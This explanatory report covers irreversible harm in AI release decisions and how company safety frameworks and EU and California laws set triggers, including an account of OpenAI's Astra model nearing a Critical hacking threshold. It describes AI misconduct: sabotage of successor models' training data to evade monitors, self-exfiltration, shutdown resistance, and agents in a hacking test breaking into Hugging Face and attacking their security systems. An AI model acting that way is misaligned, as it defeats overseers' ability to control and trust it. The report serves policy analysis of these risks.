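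Learning from release can make an optimistic developer more cautious and a pessimistic one less cautious. In the main example, the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm, so a developer who could not learn would release to everyone immediately. The chance to learn reduces the best irreversible release to two-thirds of users. If the chance of a bad system is instead 26%, release loses an average of 0.4 per period, and a developer who could not learn should not release at all. But one who learns from release should start with a little under half of users, because the chance of discovering that the system is good justifies the early risk.

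In the example, being able to withdraw a system raises the value of the best available choice from 8 to 10 if people learn without release, and from 4.67 to 10 if they learn only from release. This ability is therefore most valuable when people can learn little from tests before release. A company that runs a model on its own servers has much of this ability but loses most of it by publishing the weights. It could run the model that way first and publish the weights later, although this would not reveal harms that arise only when users can modify the model.

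Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, concludes that society should run more small experiments while it can still limit the damage, rather than pause AI development. That advice suits the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to computer security, but not a harm that could destroy the society running the experiment. The two-period model assumes that people will survive into the second period and be able to act on what they have learned. Human extinction would leave nobody to act, and after a permanent loss of control people might understand the problem but be unable to fix it.

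### Sunstein's irreversible harm precautionary principle

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed a more specific version, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

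The term "option" comes from finance, where an investor can pay now for the right to buy a share at a fixed price in six months. If the share price falls below that price, the investor does not use the right and loses only what they paid for it. Similarly, a regulator buys an option by paying for a precaution that may turn out to be unnecessary. Sunstein calls the extra amount worth paying an "irreversibility premium" and compares it to the care people take before marrying where divorce is difficult.

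Gans describes a precaution of this kind for AI, though not as an application of Sunstein's principle. People may one day use AI to forge so many historical documents that nobody can tell which are real. A library could protect against this by registering digital copies of existing records now, with timestamps that nobody can alter. The library will have wasted some money if the forgeries never come, but if it waits until they do, it will be too late to register the records.

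The principle can also justify a duty to think before acting. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. Courts have insisted that agencies prepare their environmental statements early enough to consider the effects before making the commitment. Agencies may still go ahead after considering them. An AI law could similarly require developers to justify a release that they could not take back.

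Sunstein's principle does not set the size of the premium, which depends on the details of each case. It is also open to abuse. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interest groups may exploit a lack of scientific evidence and that governments can misuse precaution for protectionism. An established AI company could correctly describe a competitor's open release as irreversible and ask for a ban that mainly protected its own sales.

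### Waiting can be irreversible too

The cautious choice can also close off options. In Sunstein's example of climate policy, a country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which carry their own irreversible risks. Companies also can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild. Sunstein writes that regulators are often dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", meaning that both acting and waiting can have effects that can't be undone.

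Climate policy also shows that "wait and learn" is ambiguous. A logger who waits leaves the forest standing, and an AI developer who waits leaves the system unreleased, but a climate regulator who waits allows emissions to continue and harm to build up.

If a regulator holds back an AI system that detects cancer early, some patients may die who would have lived, and approving it a year later will not help them. Rules can also discourage people from inventing things. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. However, patents are only a rough measure of innovation, and the fall alone does not show that the missing inventions were lost for good.

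One reply is that the two-period example already includes the ordinary loss from delay, because a developer who waits gains nothing in the first period. That loss should include the benefits patients would have received. The example leaves out lasting damage from the delay itself, such as the break-up of a research team that nobody could reassemble. If that damage came to more than 4, irreversible release would be better than waiting, even when laboratory tests were about to settle the question.

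The objection therefore defeats any rule based only on the irreversible effects of release. But it does not show that pausing is usually as hard to undo as releasing, since a regulator can lift a pause next year and nobody can recall published weights. A permanent ban, or a pause long enough for the experts to leave the field, is harder to defend as a way of keeping options open.

### Better information does not always favour caution

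Arrow and Fisher's result holds most reliably when the choice is all or nothing. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) proves that expecting more information makes people less inclined to take an action that fixes all their later choices. The result also holds in Epstein's model of a planner who can pave any amount of farmland for roads but can never turn the roads back into farms. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave now.

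Expecting to learn more is not always a reason to keep options open. Epstein shows that people who will soon learn which investments are good may save either more or less as a result. Spending money is irreversible, which is a reason to save more until they know. But better information also makes each pound of savings more useful, so they may need to save less.

Many kinds of pollution resemble the savings problem, because the harm builds up with use and people can cut back later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on total consumption over time. The prospect of better science encourages people to delay sacrifices until they know which ones are necessary. But it also gives them a reason to build up a safety margin now, because people who plan to adjust later will consume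 a lot if the news is good, which exposes them to more risk overall.

Gollier and colleagues find that the second effect wins only if

prudence > 2 × absolute risk aversion

Absolute risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes risk, and prudence measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. If v is the person's utility function, which gives their satisfaction from each level of consumption, absolute risk aversion is −v″/v′ and prudence is −v‴/v″.

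Economists often use utility functions in which a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, describes a person's attitude to risk. With these functions, prudence is more than twice risk aversion, as the condition requires, only if the coefficient is below 1. At a consumption level of c, a coefficient of 0.5 gives a prudence of 1.5/c, which is more than twice the risk aversion of 0.5/c. A coefficient of 2 gives a prudence of 3/c, which is less than twice the risk aversion of 2/c, so the prospect of better science would justify consuming more of the product now. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

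Some later work is more favourable to caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In AI, the objection matters most for harms that build up with use, such as a society's growing dependence on automated systems. It matters much less for a decision to publish a model's weights, which is close to Epstein's all-or-nothing case.

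### Irreversibility cannot replace severity

Some reversible harms are much worse than some irreversible ones. A computer failure that closes a country's banks for a month does far more damage than the permanent deletion of one family's holiday photographs. The same is true in the two-period example if the amounts of harm differ. Suppose people will learn whether the system is bad even if it isn't released, so waiting is worth 8. If a bad system would do 100 of harm per period, even reversible release is worth −2, and the developer should wait. If it would do only 15, irreversible release is worth 14, and the developer should go ahead.

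Sunstein accepts that being irreversible does not make a trivial harm serious. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is irreversible but does not call for a special principle to prevent it. Irreversibility works as an "amplifier" that makes serious harms worse. The Rio Declaration's wording, "serious or irreversible", is less careful because it would include a trivial change as long as it was permanent. According to Sunstein, American courts require harm to be likely and serious as well as irreparable before they issue a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting until the case is decided.

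Severity can be hard to compare because the two-period sum requires every gain and loss to be in the same unit. Sunstein argues that people who call a species' extinction irreversible often mean that the species was unique and that no amount of money is equivalent to it. They do not mean that it was infinitely valuable, since they accept some risk to such things. This second meaning of irreversibility is unrelated to waiting for information, and it does not determine how much to spend on precautions. A legislator who believes that losing human control over AI would be this kind of loss would still have to decide how small a chance of it to accept.

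## What triggers do company safety policies use, and how well have they worked?

AI companies wrote triggers into voluntary safety policies before governments wrote them into law. Rules in California, New York and the EU have since built on those policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The leading companies have mostly chosen which harms to plan for based on their effects, sometimes including whether those effects could be undone, and then tied their safeguards to what a model can do.

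### How OpenAI decides which abilities to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, deals with "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the ability to severe harm.
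- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet the definition above.
- Net new: people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

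Only the last criterion concerns irreversibility, and a harm can meet it without being irreversible. A cyberattack that closed a country's banks for a month would meet it even if the banks recovered fully, because people would feel the damage immediately. Only slower harms have to be irreversible to meet it. The criterion also doesn't specify how much time and money a "feasible" remedy may take.

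Three kinds of ability meet all five criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice make a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a new one as dangerous as the worst known agents. Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, it must "halt further development".

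Testers applying these thresholds measure only what the model can do. In OpenAI's policy, effects pick the subject and capabilities pull the trigger.

The "measurable" criterion can exclude a danger even if its effects would be permanent. For example, OpenAI does not track a model's ability to help build nuclear weapons as closely as it tracks hacking, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. OpenAI calls nuclear weapons a "Research Category", meaning a subject it studies in case it needs to track it later.

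Autonomous replication and adaptation is also a Research Category. OpenAI defines it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The first version of the framework covered it under the broader heading "Model Autonomy". In April 2025, OpenAI split that heading and tracked only self-improvement, because it thought the threat models for the other parts were not yet mature. The only response OpenAI lists for autonomous replication is to make it a tracked category. If testers found a model that could do all this, the finding would lead to a policy change rather than directly to a safeguard.

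Related behaviour can still affect what OpenAI does once a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category. If that model can also carry out long tasks without direction, OpenAI must report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. If the model tends to undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that they would work anyway. A model that resisted shutdown but was only moderately good at biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger either requirement.

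OpenAI has one trigger based on an effect that has already occurred. A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it has made AI research much faster. To meet the second condition, it must bring about an improvement equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and the faster pace must last for several months. OpenAI calls this condition a "lagging indicator". A company that relied on it alone would spend those months developing a Critical model without the safeguards such a model needs.

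In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document separate from its *Preparedness Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and hacking. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons, research and sabotage

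Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) lists four thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The two for chemical and biological weapons are ordinary capability thresholds. The first covers known weapons and keeps the earlier policy's test, which is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training. A model crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic means specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide.

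Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met by either an ability or an effect. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

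"Twice the normal rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computation as the year before and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold increase. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate of progress has doubled when one year brings an 81-fold increase. Anthropic also compares the new rate with the fastest rate developers sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

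It can be hard to tell what caused such an effect. In July 2026, Anthropic considered a case in which AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but other sources of progress slowed by the same amount. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the overall trend might continue. In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

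Of these companies' triggers, Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to one based on irreversible harm. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive people. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely later on. This is a prospective-outcome rule that considers several steps between capability and harm, so the same model could meet the threshold when used inside an AI company but not when run on a laptop with no access to anything important.

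The sabotage only has to make a catastrophe more likely, not cause one itself, and Anthropic does not specify how large an increase in risk is "substantial". In the near term, Anthropic is most concerned about systems that work inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Suppose a coding agent corrupts the next model's training data so that the model will hide security flaws in the software it writes. Engineers who discover this before release can discard the model and train another. If nobody notices, the model may help train its successor, and the problem may spread to every system it works on.

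This makes the threshold easier to test. Nobody can measure how much an act of sabotage changes the odds of a catastrophe years later, but testers can give a model opportunities for sabotage and see whether it gets anything past the people and programs monitoring it. However, whether an act is noticed doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. A developer may find out within a minute that a model has copied itself to computers abroad and still be unable to delete the copies, while a flaw that nobody notices for a month may take an afternoon to repair. Anthropic's word "generally" allows for such cases, but a company that tested only for undetected sabotage would miss acts that are detected but can't be undone.

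Anthropic recommends that developers whose systems cross this threshold make a "strong argument" that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, developers can argue mainly that their models lack the ability. As the models improve, developers will probably have to rely on restricting what the models can reach, monitoring them, and showing that they have no tendency to deceive people. The rule refers to an outcome, but the earliest evidence for meeting it would come from capability tests.

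Resistance to shutdown does not have its own threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had one for autonomous replication, but the company changed it to a "checkpoint" in October 2024 because it had concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not justify stricter protection. Reaching a checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but does not automatically require those safeguards. Six months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI also stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger.

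### Google DeepMind and Meta

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, compares the policies of twelve companies. Only Google DeepMind covers all four areas that SaferAI looks for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It sets what it calls Critical Capability Levels in each.

Google DeepMind also has levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model could work out how to get around human oversight in ways that people could not monitor. These levels constrain the company little, although they look like a capability threshold for loss of control. The company describes its misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no criteria for acceptable risk at those levels. It says it is still researching what to do about a model at the highest level.

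Google DeepMind considers permanence when reasoning about model theft. It recommends much stronger security for models that can greatly speed up AI research, because a stolen copy could harm society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, perhaps with "long-lasting consequences". A capability still triggers the safeguard, but how strict it should be depends on how long the effect is expected to last.

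The Meta framework that SaferAI assessed starts with a list of harms it calls "catastrophic outcomes", such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. For each outcome, Meta describes ways it could happen, then lists the abilities a model would need. One scenario is a fully automated break-in at a large company that has installed every security update and uses multi-factor authentication. The abilities needed include solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

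Meta commits to stopping development if a model could "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and its safeguards do not work. This is close to a prospective-outcome rule, because Meta has to consider every step between a model's abilities and a disaster. But "uniquely" makes the rule much narrower. If criminals can already carry out the scenario with another company's model, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, although a second tool might still lead to more attacks.

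All four companies therefore refer to effects somewhere, but for different purposes:

| Company | Effect | How the company uses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Severe harm that is immediate or has no feasible remedy | To choose which abilities to track |
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time | As one way to reach Critical in self-improvement |
| Anthropic | AI progress at twice the normal rate | As one way to cross the automated-research threshold |
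| Anthropic | Sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of catastrophe | To define the misalignment threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Long-lasting damage to society's ability to govern AI | To justify stronger security |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes | To work out which abilities matter |

Only the two effects concerning the speed of research can meet a threshold after they have happened. A company can observe these internally and can hope to respond before they hurt anyone, but it could not sensibly wait to observe the other effects.

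### Why Anthropic replaced fixed levels with risk reports

Anthropic's original policy was the best-known example of an if-then commitment. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic matched each level of capability with required safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels, and promised to pause development and deployment if these were not ready in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

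The original rules were difficult to comply with from the start. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The policy also required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold increase in the computing effort behind a model took it past a threshold. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to confirm that this buffer existed, because nobody could predict so precisely how models would improve.

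Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created much risk, and in October 2024 it made the rules more flexible. It stopped specifying tests in advance and required staff to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It made this change because fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

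By early 2026, making that case had also become difficult. The AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which the policy required only for models past the threshold. Two weeks later, it released the new policy.

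Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In the policy itself, Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. One is that long lists of safeguards for future models had proved "overly rigid". The other is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would be less able to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

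Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company describes what its models can do, how they tend to behave, who might misuse them and how well the safeguards work. It must also explain whether any model has crossed a threshold and why the benefits of going ahead justify the risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

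These reports can cover questions that a capability threshold ignores, including a system's access, its propensities and the chance that someone would notice sabotage. But outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether Anthropic has kept its word, because whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of opinion, unlike whether a test was three days late. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ultimately judge such arguments for the whole industry. For now, it requires an outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

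The commitments to pause now depend on competitors as well. They cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. In a close race against careless competitors, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which of these situations it is in.

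SaferAI notes that the rewrite removed Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what other companies do, but credits the company for explaining why. It contrasts this with xAI, which changed many promises from "would" to "may" between February and August 2025 without giving reasons. SaferAI also warns that standards could fall across the industry if companies judge their risks relative to each other's. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same danger as a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model adds only a little risk over the last one while the total keeps rising.

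Anthropic has partly answered this objection by promising to state the absolute level of risk from its models, even when its own contribution is small. Readers of its reports should therefore be able to see when the total risk rises, but the policy does not require Anthropic to stop when that happens.

OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account, but with more conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

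### What happened when OpenAI's Astra model neared a Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its most serious threshold for the first time. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing.

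A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt the development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards, but did not clearly cover a model that might be Critical. For a system that "appears likely" to cross a threshold, it required OpenAI to start work on the safeguards, but that passage did not mention a halt. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it was still describing changes to the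 framework as future work.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The requirement to "halt further development" could mean that all training had to stop. It could also be read as not yet applying, because OpenAI had not yet found the model to be Critical, or as satisfied as soon as the company specified the new controls.

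It is also unclear how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to a separate incident, in which AI agents taking an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI might have paused that training even without thresholds in its framework.

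The finding about Astra did lead to some measures. OpenAI required its strictest security for all training and testing of the model, and many of these projects stayed on hold until staff could move them to better-isolated computers. It also extended monitoring, previously required only for training and tests, to every use of Astra with tools. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

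OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In a separate exercise led by experts, it built an attack that could take over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a single file.

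In the same announcement, OpenAI said its safeguards were now sufficient for release. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, put stricter limits on users it considers risky, and added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. It planned to offer advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people working on cyber defence. OpenAI warned that these measures would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work not directly related to security. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

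The threshold worked well as a warning. It gave OpenAI a reason to look for a particular ability, and the company announced its concern within a day, tightened its security and delayed a valuable product. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

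OpenAI's Preparedness Framework worked less well as a commitment made in advance. It described the safeguards for a High model in some detail, but those for a Critical model did not exist in April 2025. OpenAI worked out those safeguards while it had a promising model waiting, then decided for itself that they were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the second version, had already argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company has to be that they work.

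When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. Other safeguards may stop some of the remaining attempts. But the framework does not specify what refusal rate a Critical model needs, so nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5% was high enough.

### Vague thresholds and missing context

The same problem affects the whole industry. SaferAI scored the twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score appears to reflect its policy before the 2026 rewrite.

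Most companies describe their thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift", without specifying how much help is meaningful. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting thresholds in numbers. None has a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that no more than 1% of attempts to trick the model may succeed. None states both how likely and how severe a harm it would accept, so no one can check whether a given threshold and its safeguards keep the risk low enough.

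These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores also depend on judgment. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considers a wider range of evidence. The totals are low partly because of the standard chosen, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop methods that other industries developed over decades. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so known methods could close many of the gaps.

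More precise thresholds would still not account for conditions outside the model. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking these conditions, such as how skilled attackers are or how cheaply they can get dangerous help from a model. Suppose a model's hacking ability stays the same for a year. The risk would still rise if criminals learned to use the model better, or fall if banks and hospitals repaired their software. A threshold based only on the model's ability would not reflect either change.

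Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards hard to justify or adjust, because companies no longer connect them to a particular way people could get hurt. They also point out that some harms do not appear in capability tests. For example, a system used to screen job applicants could violate people's rights without being especially capable.

Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is a hypothetical world with only the AI models of 2023. These fixed dates keep the baseline from shifting as models improve. A test such as Meta's, which compares a model with what other tools can already do, becomes easier to pass each time someone else releases a dangerous model.

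Capability is an especially poor guide to how a system will behave. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although OpenAI rates its capabilities as more dangerous. The tests were simulated, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

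The best argument for capability thresholds is that a model's good behaviour may not last. If someone stole Astra and undid its training to refuse harmful requests, its good behaviour in OpenAI's tests would no longer matter, and the thief would have a more powerful tool than GPT-5.6 Sol. Capability tests help people judge how much damage to prepare for if other protections fail. They are much less useful for estimating how likely those protections are to fail, or for choosing between two ways of deploying the same model.

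That limitation is most serious for loss of control, where a system's own behaviour is part of the danger. SaferAI found that assurance measures against this risk were the weakest part of the companies' plans for reducing risk, with a median score of 6%. Most companies described research they hoped to do rather than committing to specific safeguards.

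## What triggers do laws and treaty proposals use?

Legislators have borrowed much of their approach from company safety policies, although a company cannot rewrite a law the way Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026. They typically use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, describe the danger as an outcome, and let developers decide which abilities could lead to it. In most laws now in force, the outcome itself becomes a trigger only after it has happened.

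### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk.

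The compute threshold therefore stands in for the definition's capability threshold, which rises as the best models improve. The number of operations, however, stays the same until the Commission changes it.

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

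The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) separates the "essential" characteristics of a systemic risk from contributing ones. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Being "difficult or impossible to reverse" is only a contributing characteristic, like the potential to happen very fast or set off a chain reaction.

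Suppose a clerk uses a small, outdated model to tidy a town's files, and it deletes the only copy of the land records. The loss is permanent, but the code does not treat the risk as systemic, because a weak model was enough to cause the loss and the risk is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities. A large enough cyberattack could qualify as a systemic risk even if it did no lasting damage.

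In practice, permanence matters mostly for borderline risks. Companies that sign the code must list the risks their model might pose, examine the characteristics of each, and decide which are systemic. A company unsure whether damage to public trust in photographs is a systemic risk, for example, would have to consider how hard that damage is to reverse. If it decided the risk was systemic, it would have to write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm is. But the code does not specify how much weight to give permanence, and permanence does not automatically require stronger safeguards.

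Signatories must always assess loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so these risks do not go through this selection process. Loss of control is an outcome, but for it and the other three risks, the code requires signatories to define measurable tiers "in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not reached. They may add propensities or risk estimates to these tiers but cannot leave capabilities out. For other systemic risks, they can use different criteria if capability tiers do not suit the risk.

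Signatories must therefore define loss of control in terms of capability levels, even though Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities matter. OpenAI's policy works much the same way.

The code goes further than a pure capability rule in some ways. Signatories must also consider a model's propensities, its access to tools and how many people use it. If a company gives an existing model new tools or builds it into a different product in a way that undermines the case that the risk is acceptable, the company must update its report to regulators. A signatory may go ahead only if it judges the overall risk acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary. This is a prospective-outcome rule, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

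### When companies must report incidents in the EU

Irreversibility directly triggers one duty in the code. If a model leads to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, its developer must report the disruption within two days of learning of the model's involvement. The developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment.

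The code oddly treats a permanent disruption to a water company as more urgent than a death. The word "irreversible" also makes the rule hard to apply. If an attack blacks out a region, engineers may not know within two days whether they can repair the grid. A developer must report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption, but the code has no similar provision for a developer that only suspects the disruption is permanent. "Serious and irreversible" is also much narrower than the Rio Declaration's "serious or irreversible". A three-week blackout would be serious, but the two-day deadline might not apply because the power came back.

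The phrase comes from the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition includes serious harm to property, but lawyers appear to read "property" as physical objects. A model that broke into a company's servers and damaged nothing physical might therefore not meet the definition.

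The Commission's guidelines and the code address this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, including those in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Neither document is binding. Loss of control still has no category of its own, so developers have no clear duty to report a model that stops obeying its operators but does not hurt anyone or breach any system. The institute argues that developers should have to report such cases and that the EU should also cover incidents involving only internal models, since the Act may not apply to a model that its developer never put on the EU market.

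### California's SB 53

California's law has a different trigger at each stage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that the compute threshold could miss important models. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends that covered developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, regardless of the compute used to train them. From January 2027, the law requires a state department to recommend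 each year whether to update its definition of covered developers.

The law describes the danger itself as an outcome. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
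- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

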